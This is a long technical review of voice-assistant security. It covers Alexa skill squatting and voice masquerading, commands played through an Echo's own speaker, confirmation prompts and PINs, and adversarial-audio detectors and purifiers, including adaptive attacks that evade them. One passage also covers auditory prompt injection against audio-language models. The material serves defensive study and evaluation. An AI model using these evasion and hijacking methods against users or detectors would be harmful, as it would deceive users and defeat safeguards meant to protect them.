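Amazon's written rules cover some of these attacks. Amazon's *Design the Invocation Name for Your Skill* allows only developers who can prove they own a brand to use it as a name, so a cleaning guide can't call itself "roomba". It also bans one-word names, except for brands and some German compounds. This ban is useful because the names that Alexa misheard most in 2018 tended to be short, but it exempts one-word brands such as Uber and Lyft, which are among the most valuable targets.

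Amazon's older guidance, *Tips for Choosing an Invocation Name for Your Alexa Custom Skill* (2016), also banned words that open a skill, such as "ask" and "tell", and connecting words such as "from". It banned "the" in two-word names, which would not have affected the three-word name "the sleep sounds". By 2021, testers were sending developers advice on avoiding overlaps, according to Amazon's *Steps to Avoid Overlaps When Choosing an Invocation Name* (2021).

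It is less clear whether Amazon forbids duplicate names. Lentzsch and colleagues report that names do not have to be unique. Hooda and colleagues report that the guidelines prohibit duplicate and similar-sounding names, but that Amazon does not use software to enforce this. The thousands of shared names in the store suggest that any such rule had little effect.

Human reviewers have missed obvious imitations. Amazon approved all five attack names that Zhang and colleagues submitted, including "smart gap", an imitation of "smart cap", and an exact copy of "sleep sounds". Hooda and colleagues later submitted a skill called "PhitBit", with the invocation name "phit bit". Amazon stopped them from copying Fitbit's graphics but let them list Fitbit's own login and privacy pages as the skill's. During one review, a tester asked for PhitBit, got the real Fitbit skill instead, and complained that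 PhitBit didn't work. Amazon approved a later submission, but the researchers never published it, so no customer could open it.

The decisions also seem inconsistent. VPA Sec Lab's *Experiment Results* describes a test skill that Amazon rejected once and then certified, and concludes that the process relies largely on manual testing. Lentzsch and colleagues published skills under the developer names "Microsoft", "Samsung" and "Ring", but a reviewer objected to "Philips".

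Even a careful review covers only what a skill does at the time. Skills run on their developers' servers, and Lentzsch and colleagues showed that a developer can change the code after approval without a new review. Their trip-planning skill passed review and then started asking users for their phone numbers. A store that approves a sound-alike skill because it looks harmless would miss such a change, but a rule against sound-alike names would still block the skill.

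Google's store is no longer available for comparison because Google shut down Conversational Actions, its platform for third-party voice applications, in June 2023. The shutdown made it impossible to squat such applications on Google Assistant, but it also removed the legitimate ones.

### Has anyone squatted a skill on purpose?

Some skills look suspicious, but no study here proves that any was malicious. Zhang and colleagues found an Alexa skill called "me a dog fact". The name makes little sense alone, but it fits the request "tell me a dog fact" better than the name of the popular skill "dog fact" does. They also found a scuba-diving quiz and a football skill that shared the invocation name "space geek" with 18 skills that gave facts about the universe. These developers may have wanted to attract other skills' users, but drawing people to a quiz is much less serious than stealing a password.

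Lentzsch and colleagues looked for more systematic abuse in their 2020 data. They selected 338 pairs of very similar names and removed those that sounded different, which left 85. Of these, 32 were homophones or near-homophones, 29 differed in spelling, 18 in punctuation and 6 in the spaces between words. Some developers had registered two versions of their own skill's name, such as "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal", probably to make the skill easier to open. The researchers found no large-scale malicious squatting, though they note that Amazon may have taken measures against it after the earlier studies.

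They also searched only for names that were almost identical, so they would have missed a pair like "mill" and "no", and probably "sleep sounds please" as well.

When they tested 36 of the pairs, Alexa opened the same skill on both of their accounts in 28 cases. It usually chose the ordinary spelling, such as "snake facts" over "snek facts". It also chose "farmers market" over "farmer's market", and joined words over separate ones in five of six cases. This makes a misspelt imitation of an ordinary name a weak attack. But many companies choose unusual spellings for their brands, and the same tendency could favour an attacker who uses the ordinary spelling, such as an impostor of Lyft called "Lift".

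## Do confirmation prompts stop misheard commands?

A store can't keep out every confusing name, so the assistant can also check with the user before it acts. Such a check didn't stop an Echo from sending a family's private conversation to one of their contacts in May 2018. According to Amazon, Alexa asked two questions before it sent the recording.

### The Portland recording

The family, who lived in Portland, Oregon, found out when one of the husband's employees phoned and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. He had received an audio file of the couple talking about hardwood floors, as Hessler (2018), in *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation*, reports. Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her*, prints Amazon's explanation, which involves four errors in a row:

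1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", so the Echo woke up.
2. Alexa interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked "To whom?" and interpreted more of the conversation as a name in the contact list.
4. Alexa asked whether that name was right, and interpreted yet more of the conversation as "right".

The family said they did not hear the device's prompt, "To whom?", according to Android Authority's *Amazon Echo device recorded and sent a family’s conversation without their consent* (2018). If so, they had no reason to stop talking, and Alexa processed their conversation as answers to its prompts.

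Amazon called this chain of events unlikely, and a simple calculation makes it look almost impossible. Suppose that each of the three steps after the false wake-up wrongly accepts background talk 1% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all three go wrong is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million for each false wake-up. Hessler cites a forecast that over 40 million Americans would use Amazon's speakers each month. If each of them had one false wake-up, about 40 would still have a recording sent to a contact.

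The errors are not independent, though, so the right formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(all three fail) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here P(B | A) is the chance that the second check fails if the first has failed. The same microphone picks up the same conversation at every step, and the same recogniser transcribes it. If people were talking in a way that confused the recogniser a few seconds ago, they are probably still doing so. Amazon gave no error rates, but suppose that the second and third checks fail 30% and 50% of the time once the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15%, which is 1,500 times what it would be if the checks were independent and each failed 1% of the time.

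Alexa's two questions were also easy to answer by accident. People often say "right" in conversation. Any name in the contact list would answer the question about the recipient, so a longer list makes an accidental answer more likely. If a stretch of talk has a 0.1% chance of sounding like any particular contact's name, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of sounding like at least one of 200.

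A confirmation prompt does little to stop an attacker, who can supply the wake word, the request and the answer to the prompt, and can test each one beforehand. Each is then very likely to work, and the probability that all three work is also close to 1.

### Answering the question in advance

In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) carried out such an attack using only the victim's own Echo. They found that the device obeyed commands from its own loudspeaker. An attacker who is alone with an Echo for about 25 seconds can pair a phone or laptop with it over Bluetooth, without a PIN, and play audio files through it later. An attacker without physical access can publish a skill that plays a radio station and trick the victim into opening it, for example by squatting on another skill's name.

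Long commands failed at first because an Echo lowers the volume of whatever it is playing when it detects the wake word, which made the rest of the command too quiet. But after the researchers played "Echo, turn off" over Bluetooth, the device stopped lowering the volume for the rest of the stream.

Alexa asked for confirmation before some actions, but the question came at a predictable time, so the attacker didn't need to hear it. The researchers added a "yes" about six seconds after the command.

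| Action | Successful attempts | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the lights | 14 of 15 | sometimes |
| Call a 14-digit phone number | 11 of 15 | yes |
| Buy something from Amazon | 5 of 5 | yes |
| Change a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | sometimes |

In one of the five purchases, Alexa misheard the product and put a different one in the basket, and the "yes" confirmed that purchase. The phone calls failed when Alexa got a digit wrong. So recognition errors stopped more of these attacks than the confirmation prompts did.

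These results come from few attempts, and all of them relied on the volume flaw. The researchers used a third-generation Echo Dot and commands in a synthetic voice from Google. The paper reports a success rate of 99%, but only when objects close around the Echo reflected the sound back to its microphone. In other positions the average was above 50%. The 99% must be an average over several commands, because the best voice scored 9 out of 10 for "call mom" in that position, which means at most 90% under the paper's rounding rule.

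The main weakness of the attack is that people can hear it. In tests in three homes, everyone in the same room heard the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room could make them out. The researchers also tried hidden commands made with Devil's Whisper, but at most two in a hundred worked. An attacker would therefore wait until the residents were asleep or out, when nobody else would answer Alexa's request for confirmation. In all three homes, the researchers could reconnect to the Echo and give it commands from outside, in two cases through two walls.

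The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium severity. In November it was still working on fixes, which were planned for December. One remedy the researchers suggest is for the Echo to ignore wake words that it plays itself. This would stop attacks through the Echo's own loudspeaker, but not a "yes" played from another loudspeaker in the room.

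### Homophones sound the same when read back

Alexa's last question in Portland included the contact's name. Reading a name back can expose some errors that rules about similar names miss. Someone who asked for "Mill", for example, would notice if Alexa offered to open "No".

Spoken confirmation prompts don't catch homophones. Suppose a customer asks for Capital One, and Alexa is about to open a squatting skill called "Capital Won". If Alexa asks, "Capital Won, right?", the customer hears the name they asked for and says yes, and would say yes again if asked a second time.

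The assistant could add something that does differ, such as the developer's name. But Lentzsch and colleagues published skills under the names "Microsoft" and "Samsung", so this works only if the store verifies who its developers are. Spelling the name aloud would also work, but few people would put up with that every time they checked their balance.

### Skills that imitate the assistant

A prompt is also useless if it comes from the attacker. Alexa reads a skill's replies aloud, so a skill normally speaks in the same voice as the assistant. A malicious skill can therefore pretend to be the assistant or another skill. Zhang and colleagues, who published the imitations of "sleep sounds", call this attack voice masquerading.

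Google gave its Assistant a different accent from third-party applications so that users could hear which one was speaking. The assistant introduced each application by saying "Sure, here is", followed by the name and a short sound, and a second sound marked the application's end. The researchers recorded these signals and had their own application play the recording. Participants did not detect the imitation, but the paper doesn't report how many people were tested. Using Google's test tool, the researchers also found that the assistant would read out, in its own accent, any text a developer entered as the application's name.

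A malicious skill can use this trick to fake a switch to another skill. Suppose a user says "Open Capital One" while the malicious skill is running. At the time, neither Alexa nor Google Assistant could switch skills mid-session, so the request went to the malicious skill, which could announce that it was opening Capital One and then ask for account details. About a quarter of the Echo and Google Home owners surveyed had tried to open one skill from inside another.

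A skill can also pretend to close by saying "Goodbye" and then playing silence, which keeps the session open. On Alexa, the researchers could play 90 seconds of silence and then another 90 seconds as a reminder, with the 6 seconds that Alexa allowed for a reply after each, for a total of 192 seconds. If anyone spoke while Alexa was listening for a reply, the skill received a transcript and could start again. Saying "stop" might not end the session, because Alexa passed the word to the skill and relied on the skill to close itself. Only "exit" always worked, but 14% of the Alexa users surveyed said it, while 91% said "stop". The light on the device stayed on, but 78% of participants judged whether a skill had ended by a goodbye or by silence.

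Zhang and colleagues' published skills received 9,582 requests in ordinary use. Of these, 52 were attempts to open a different skill and 485 were attempts to stop. An attacker could have exploited these attempts, but the researchers did not.

Esposito and colleagues later kept a skill open for much longer. Amazon's rules limited each pause in Alexa's speech to ten seconds, but the software let a skill chain more than 400 of them, for a total of over an hour. Their skill sent each request to the real Alexa service, then read out the reply about five seconds later. In the three homes, it captured all 41 requests. Everyone noticed that Alexa was slow and sometimes wrong, and attributed this to a bug. Only one participant restarted the device, because of a blinking light.

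Zhang and colleagues built a two-part detector as a defence. One part compares a skill's replies with phrases that only the assistant should use, and the other looks for requests that the user probably meant for the assistant. The detector caught all 25 attacks that the researchers wrote to test it. It also flagged 341 requests to their published skills as meant for the assistant, and 326 of these (95.6%) were, but the researchers did not measure how many such requests it missed.

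The first part has little room for error. It scores how similar two phrases are, and the researchers set the threshold for an alarm at 0.8. The highest score for a legitimate reply was 0.79, and the lowest for a reworded assistant phrase was 0.83. An attacker who could run the detector might keep rewording a phrase until it scored below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the detector works could evade it.

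### Spoken PINs and speaker recognition

People rarely say four particular digits in conversation, so a spoken PIN would almost certainly have stopped the Portland message. It would also block a prerecorded "yes". If the PIN is random and the device allows three attempts, a guesser has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success.

But anyone in the room can overhear a PIN, and a masquerading skill can ask for it. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, updated in July 2026, describes a way to keep the PIN from an honest skill. The skill hands the conversation to Alexa, which asks for the PIN, checks it along with the speaker's voice, and returns only the result. This protects less against a dishonest skill, which could skip the procedure and ask, "What's your profile PIN?" in Alexa's voice.

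A correct PIN identifies the customer but doesn't confirm what the customer wants. In Amazon's example, a user orders a ride, hears the price, agrees and gives the PIN. If the request for Lyft had opened an impostor called "Lift", all of these steps could have gone the same way. Honest users also have to say the PIN aloud whenever they need it, which gradually reveals it to the whole household.

Speaker recognition, which compares the voice with recordings of the owner, is less trouble than a confirmation prompt. It can reject a stranger, a television or the synthetic voice that Esposito and colleagues used. But it would not have helped in Portland if the system had recognised the family's voices, because they were the ones speaking. It doesn't stop skill squatting either, because the real customer makes the request.

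An attacker can try to get past speaker recognition with a recording or an imitation of the owner's voice. A malicious skill is a poor source of recordings because it receives only text, but many people's voices are easy to find in online videos. Esposito and colleagues write that Alexa's voice training did not lock actions, which they attribute to known attacks on speaker recognition. They recommend training such systems on replayed and synthetic commands, including some played from a loudspeaker directly beneath the microphones. They noticed that an Echo stopped responding to some clips after repeated use, probably as a defence against replayed recordings. Slightly changing the pitch made the clips work again.

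An assistant that requires both a recognised voice and a PIN lets through far fewer impostors than one that asks for the PIN only when it doesn't recognise the voice. Suppose speaker recognition wrongly accepts an impostor 2% of the time, the impostor guesses the PIN 0.03% of the time, and the errors are independent. The impostor succeeds 0.0006% of the time if the assistant requires both, but just over 2% of the time if the PIN is only a fallback, so the fallback PIN adds almost no protection. Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices* describes the fallback arrangement as an option for Alexa purchases.

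A lock that requires both a voice match and a spoken PIN can still fail if an attacker records the owner unlocking the door. The recording contains the right voice and PIN, so replaying it can pass both checks.

### Approval on a phone

If a purchase requires a tap on the owner's phone, neither background talk nor a hidden command can complete it. The tap is therefore a much more independent check than another spoken question. A screen can also show the difference between "Capital One" and "Capital Won", which sound the same.

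A confirmation prompt works only if the assistant's maker controls the message. Alexa lets a skill send a "card" of text to the Alexa app, and Zhang and colleagues made one that displayed a false customer-service number. The false login prompt in the American Express attack would also have arrived on the customer's phone. A safer approval message would give the company's verified name and include no text written by the skill.

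A confirmation prompt can stop a misheard command only if the user reads it. Someone who has just asked for Capital One expects a request for approval and may tap before noticing that one word is wrong. Frequent prompts make this more likely through habituation, the tendency to stop paying attention to a signal that is almost always harmless.

Esposito and colleagues found that people overlook warning signs, though neither they nor Zhang and colleagues measured habituation to approval requests. When the researchers secretly connected a device to an Echo, the Echo announced the connection aloud. Half of the participants understood what had happened, but none thought it was malicious. In a survey of 18 Echo owners, only 27% knew that a green light meant an ongoing call. The samples are tiny, and not knowing what a light means is different from being habituated to it. Still, it would be optimistic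 to assume that people read every approval request carefully.

Having to approve commands on a phone removes most of the convenience of a voice assistant. Someone cooking has to wash their hands and find the phone, and a person who uses voice control because they can't easily use a touchscreen may not be able to approve anything. A phone check therefore makes more sense for a large payment than for a kitchen light.

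### Undoing or forbidding an action

Instead of asking another question, the assistant can accept the order, notify the owner and leave time to cancel. Esposito and colleagues note that a victim of their purchase attack would get an email from Amazon and could cancel the order. A delay can correct accidental orders as well as malicious ones if the owner sees the message in time. If an attacker places an order at three in the morning, the owner may sleep through a one-hour delay, but will probably see the message in time if the delay lasts until the next evening.

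Delays don't help with actions that must happen immediately or that nobody can reverse. A front door has to unlock promptly, and cancelling the command after a burglar has walked in achieves nothing. The Portland family could not have taken back a conversation that someone else had already heard.

For such actions, the assistant can refuse all spoken requests. This protects even against errors that nobody has thought of, because the transcript no longer matters. But it also blocks every legitimate request, and an attacker may use a route the company overlooked. For example, a ban on spoken purchases doesn't stop a malicious skill from asking for a credit-card number. After the Portland incident, Amazon offered to disable Alexa's messaging and calling features on the family's devices, but the family wanted a refund instead.

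A manufacturer can block a risky voice command and still allow its opposite. According to How-To Geek's *How to Unlock Your Smart Locks with Alexa*, Alexa could originally lock doors but not unlock them, because unlocking by voice seemed too risky. Unlocking a door because of a misheard command can let in a thief, which is a more serious error than locking someone out.

### Current rules for locks and purchases

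Amazon later allowed unlocking with a PIN. According to Consumer Reports, at launch owners had to turn the feature on in the Alexa app, re-enter their account password and choose a PIN. They then had to say the PIN every time. Three wrong attempts disabled the feature. Unlocking is still off by default, according to Amazon's instructions for smart lock makers, last modified on September 30, 2026. The lock company Solity (2026) tells customers that unlocking through Alexa requires a four-digit PIN. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires either a PIN combined with voice recognition or a PIN that the carmaker manages.

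Google has similar rules for companies that connect their products to its assistant. *Secondary User Verification* requires a PIN for unlocking, for opening doors, garages, gates and windows, for disarming an alarm, for switching a security camera on or off, and for restarting a router. The assistant passes the PIN to the device's maker, which checks it. The Chinese edition advises against relying on a plain yes-or-no question for security devices. It does require one for changing the temperature of air conditioners in Japan, but a wrong answer about temperature is much less serious.

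The rules for shopping are looser. An Alexa owner can set an optional four-digit code for purchases, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. The owner can also limit orders to recognised voices, but Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* excludes Amazon Pay transactions and digital purchases, such as Kindle books and Prime videos, from this control. Choosing "No one" in the purchase settings turns off voice shopping, according to Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*. Leaving these protections optional is probably reasonable for Amazon because customers can cancel most mistaken orders, but it is harder to justify for a payment to another company that arrives immediately.

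## Can altered audio be detected or cleaned?

A company can examine the audio before anything acts on the transcript, and either reject an altered recording or remove the alteration. This is less work for users than approving every command on a phone. It doesn't prevent skill squatting, because the audio is unaltered when someone asks for Capital One and gets "Capital Won".

Most defences against altered audio exploit its fragility. An attacker adjusts a perturbation until it is just enough to make one exact model produce the chosen text from one exact recording, so a small change to either often spoils it. Ordinary speech is much less sensitive to such changes, since a recogniser has to work with different microphones and rooms. A defence can therefore make a tiny change to a recording and treat it as suspicious if the transcript becomes a different sentence.

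### Transcribing a recording twice

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector from this idea. It works in four steps:

1. The recogniser transcribes the recording.
2. Software changes the recording slightly, and the recogniser transcribes the changed version.
3. Software counts the character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, and divides by the length of the longer transcript.
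4. If the result is above a threshold, the system rejects the recording.

One altered recording made Mozilla's DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com". When the researchers reduced each sample of it from 16 bits to 6, DeepSpeech output almost exactly what the person had said, which was "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about". The detector flags the recording because the two transcripts have hardly anything in common. The unaltered version gave the same text at both bit depths.

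The team tried five such changes on 100 recordings and their altered versions. The detector was right 95% to 100% of the time against the targeted attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Qin and colleagues, including the examples Qin's team designed to survive echoes. It was right 83% to 92% of the time against an untargeted attack, which was harder to detect because it garbles the real sentence instead of replacing it with a very different one.

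Some newer altered audio is less fragile. Liao and colleagues played 100 of their resynthesised recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was still 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for ordinary recordings treated the same way. They used only one indoor setup. They also did not test a detector, so the garbled text may still differ enough between two transcriptions to reveal the attack.

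### Attackers who know about the detector

All the attacks in that first test were older than the detector, so none was designed to evade it. A real attacker could read the paper first, so researchers also run adaptive attacks, in which they attack their own defence with full knowledge of how it works.

For a detector that compares two transcripts, the adaptive attack is simple to write down. Let g be the change that the detector makes to the recording, t the target text and d the perturbation. The attacker needs both transcripts to be the target:

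minimise −log p(t | x + d) − log p(t | g(x + d)), with |d| ≤ ε at every moment

If the search succeeds, the transcripts match and the detector does not flag the audio. After each success, Hussain and colleagues lowered the limit ε by a fifth to find how quiet the perturbation could be. In the table, an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

| Change to the recording | Accuracy, older attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Peak of the perturbation, relative to the speech |
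|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 1/184 |
| Filter out high and low frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | 1/160 |
| Store each sample in 6 bits | 98.5% | 50% | 1/68 |
| Discard samples and fill the gaps | 100% | 50% | 1/43 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 1/30 |
| The same, with a louder attack | – | 50% | 1/7 |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | 1/30 |
| The same, with a louder attack | – | 50% | 1/6 |

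Filtering looked almost perfect against the older attack, but an attacker could evade it with practically no extra effort. The last two methods were much harder to evade. Linear predictive coding describes how a vocal tract would shape the sound, then rebuilds speech from that description. The mel spectrogram method keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands and rebuilds a waveform from that. Both discard most detail that doesn't help people understand speech, so a perturbation survives only if it changes the speech-like part of the sound. The attacker could still do this, but the perturbation had to be about 30 times as large as without a detector, and the researchers describe it as clearly audible.

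A detector can also pass an adaptive test because the attack used in it was too weak. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier detector that transcribed the first part of a recording alone and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tested it against attackers who knew about it, but other researchers later evaded it every time by searching for a perturbation that worked with several cutting points.

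### Changing the model's arithmetic

The second transcription can also come from running a slightly different model on the same recording. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) changes only the precision of the recogniser's arithmetic. Computers can store a neural network's numbers in several formats. FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, FP16 about three and BF16 between two and three. Switching between them requires no retraining.

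The team trained four types of recogniser on English: a CTC model based on wav2vec 2.0, an older encoder-decoder design, a Transformer and Whisper. They also trained the first two on German. The number format rarely affected ordinary transcripts. Whisper's word error rate on clear English stayed between 2.03% and 2.05%, but the rate for one version of the older design rose from 2.87% to 5.75% in BF16.

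Altered recordings were far more sensitive to the number format. The researchers used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 100 examples for a Whisper model running in FP32. All of them produced the exact target sentence in FP32, but only 28% did in FP16 and 39% in BF16. This fits the earlier finding by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues that tiny random differences in training can stop an adversarial example from transferring to another model.

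The simplest defence is therefore to pick a format at random for each request. This is weak because 56% of these attacks still produced the exact target. An attacker can also try again. If a recording works in only one of the three formats, playing it three times has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of succeeding at least once.

To detect altered audio, PVP transcribes the recording in all three formats and averages the word error rates between each pair of transcripts. Suppose two transcripts are "open the front door" and the third is "open a fond door". The first two are identical, and each differs from the third in two words out of four, so the score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.33. Ordinary speech nearly always scores close to zero.

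Pizarro and colleagues report PVP's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered recording scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, rather than how many attacks it catches at a fixed threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. They tested PVP on Carlini and Wagner's attack and on one that hides the perturbation below the threshold of hearing, and compared it with DistriBlock, an earlier detector that measures how unsure the model is about each token.

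| Recogniser (English) | PVP | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|
| CTC, based on wav2vec 2.0 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Older encoder-decoder | 0.91–0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.94–0.99 |

PVP is clearly worse on the two newer designs, but it needs only the text. DistriBlock needs the probabilities inside the model, which a company that rents its recogniser may not have.

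### What does it cost to evade a detector?

An adaptive attacker can search for a perturbation that works in all three formats at once. Pizarro and colleagues did this on the German CTC models, and every attack against PVP produced its target sentence. They also attacked DistriBlock and two combinations of the methods. When the attacks had no detector to evade, the signal-to-noise ratio was 19.0 to 20.0 dB.

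| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | SNR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4–18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5–15.3 dB |
| PVP's score and DistriBlock's score together | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4–10.1 dB |
| DistriBlock's score in all three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5–3.6 dB |

Evading PVP alone made the perturbation only one to two decibels louder, so PVP adds very little protection against an informed attacker. The detector in the last row ended up no better than chance, but the noise needed to get past it was nearly as strong as the speech, and in one case slightly stronger, so anybody in the room would hear it.

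A hidden command is dangerous mainly because the victim doesn't notice it, so I think a defence that forces the attacker to play loud static is a real gain. But it only helps if someone is listening. A transcription service may receive a file that nobody ever plays back, and a burglar can play static to an Echo in an empty house.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary ones, so a longer search might find a quieter perturbation. The test covered 100 recordings and one type of recogniser.

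Attackers can also evade detection by giving up some effectiveness instead of adding more noise. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studied language models that take in sound directly, and tested a detector that monitors which parts of the input the model gives weight to. When the attackers steered those weights less strongly, their success rate fell by at most 0.10, and the detector missed 31% of the attacks.

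### Cleaning by compression

A detector that rejects a recording also rejects whatever the user said in it. In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that if an attacker plays a perturbation over someone's "call my mom", a detector may block the attack, but the call still doesn't happen. Cleaning is meant to remove the perturbation and keep the request.

Compression is one way to clean altered audio, because it discards detail. Prescott and colleagues tested neural audio codecs, which use one neural network to turn sound into a short list of codes and another to turn the codes back into sound. The codes come from a series of codebooks, each of which approximates what the previous ones left over. In a simplified example, a codec encodes the number 7.3 using three codebooks. The first contains 0, 4 and 8, so the codec picks the closest value, 8, which leaves −0.7. The second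 contains −1, 0 and 1, so it picks −1, which leaves 0.3. The third contains −0.25, 0 and 0.25, so it picks 0.25, and the decoder gets 8 − 1 + 0.25 = 7.25. If a perturbation changed 7.3 to 7.32, the codec would produce the same three codes, and the perturbation would disappear.

Using fewer codebooks removes more of the perturbation but also damages the speech. Against attackers who didn't know about the codec, a medium number of codebooks often worked best. The table shows word error rates for perturbations limited to 1/1000 of the recording's peak.

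| Cleaning method | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.94% | 5.17% |

The researchers then attacked the codec and recogniser together. This is difficult because a codec's output changes in jumps. Changing a value from 7.3 to 7.32, for example, has no effect on the codes, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the audio. A standard trick, called BPDA, runs the real codec but computes the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged.

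Under this attack, Whisper's error rate with the neural codecs was only about 7%, even with a perturbation limit five times as high. This is suspicious because it is lower than the rates in the table. An attacker who knows about the codec and may use a louder perturbation should do at least as well as one without these advantages, because they could reuse the simpler attack. The low rate probably reflects a weak attack rather than a good defence. The researchers' measurements support this, since the search had made little progress towards its goal.

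They therefore wrote a better one. While searching, it replaces the codec's choice of the nearest code with a weighted average of all the codes:

weight of a code ∝ exp(−distance² / τ)

Suppose the codes are 0 and 1 and the input is 0.4. The real codec outputs 0. With τ = 1 the average is about 0.45, and it changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker gets a usable gradient. The search gradually lowers τ to 0.1, where the average is about 0.12, closer to the real codec's output. The final test uses the real codec.

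This attack caused much higher error rates at small and medium numbers of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of a medium number. So a medium number had seemed best because the earlier attacks were weak. Prescott and colleagues don't claim their attack is the strongest possible, and they tested only untargeted attacks. How well a codec protects against someone trying to plant a particular command is still an open question.

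### Cleaning with a generative denoiser

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from data, and can generate new images or sounds by starting from pure noise. To clean a recording, the software first adds noise on purpose, then has the model remove it:

noisy recording = √a × recording + √(1 − a) × random noise

Each extra step lowers a and so adds more noise. The model was trained on clean speech, so it should restore the speech and leave out the perturbation.

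In the noise schedule of DiffWave, a common choice for this job, three steps give a = 0.9994 and noise with a typical size of only about 0.024, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. That is about twelve times as large as a perturbation limited to 0.002. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the original and altered recordings shrinks as noise steps accumulate. But after three steps it has shrunk by only about 0.03%, so almost all of the benefit must come from the noise masking the perturbation.

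*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) tested this method, called AudioPure, on recordings of single spoken digits. The adaptive attack computed gradients through the whole cleaning process. The system still identified 84% of the digits correctly, compared with 1% for simple filters and 71% for a model trained on adversarial examples. Cleaning reduced accuracy on unaltered digits from 100% to 97%.

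The right amount of noise depends on how strong the attack is. Against the quietest perturbations, a single step worked best, with 94% correct. Against perturbations eight times as large, accuracy rose from 0% with one step to 69% with five, then fell to 63% with ten because the noise had started to erase the speech. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be.

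Ten digits are also much easier to restore than a sentence. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly the same method on 900 English sentences with DeepSpeech, using two noise steps. The attacker's target phrases included "open all doors". Accuracy here means 100% minus the character error rate.

| Length of recording | Attacks that succeeded, before / after cleaning | Accuracy on ordinary speech, before / after | Accuracy on altered speech, after |
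|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | 71% / 0% | 78% / 65% | 46% |
| 3–4 seconds | 91% / 0% | 86% / 67% | 40% |
| 6–7 seconds | 94% / 0% | 86% / 65% | 40% |

Cleaning blocked every planted command, but it didn't recover what the speaker had said. It also damaged ordinary speech so badly that a third of the characters were transcribed wrongly, and few people would use an assistant with that error rate. The researchers didn't test adaptive attacks on the cleaning or on a detector they built from it, so the 0% attack success rate applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

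Guo and colleagues try to limit the damage by cleaning different frequency bands by different amounts, and report lower error rates than seven earlier defences. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that existing diffusion defences typically clean every recording equally. Its method adjusts the cleaning to a detector's response. The paper also warns that cleaning can erase the subtle traces that reveal a synthetic voice. An assistant that checks for fake voices should probably use the original sound for that check.

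Diffusion cleaning may also be weaker than the digit results suggest. *DiffHammer* (2024), which is not specific to audio, presents a stronger adaptive attack that works within 10 to 30 steps, and questions the reliability of such cleaning. It also considers attackers who resubmit the same input. Because the added noise is random, a recording that fails once may succeed on another attempt, as with randomly chosen number formats.

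### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one command in a million is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary commands. In a million commands, it will on average give:

attacks caught = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

There are about 1,000 false alarms for each attack caught, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary command in a million.

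Published detectors are far from having the low false alarm rate they would need. Kühne and colleagues' detector compares the transcripts before and after cleaning. It caught 94% to 98% of the attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of ordinary recordings, which would be around 200,000 false alarms per million ordinary commands. Hussain and colleagues recognise the problem, and recommend the mel spectrogram method partly because it catches the most attacks when false alarms have to be extremely rare. But they tested it on 100 ordinary recordings, which is too few to establish a very low rate. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of ordinary recordings would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 100. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 ordinary recordings without a false alarm.

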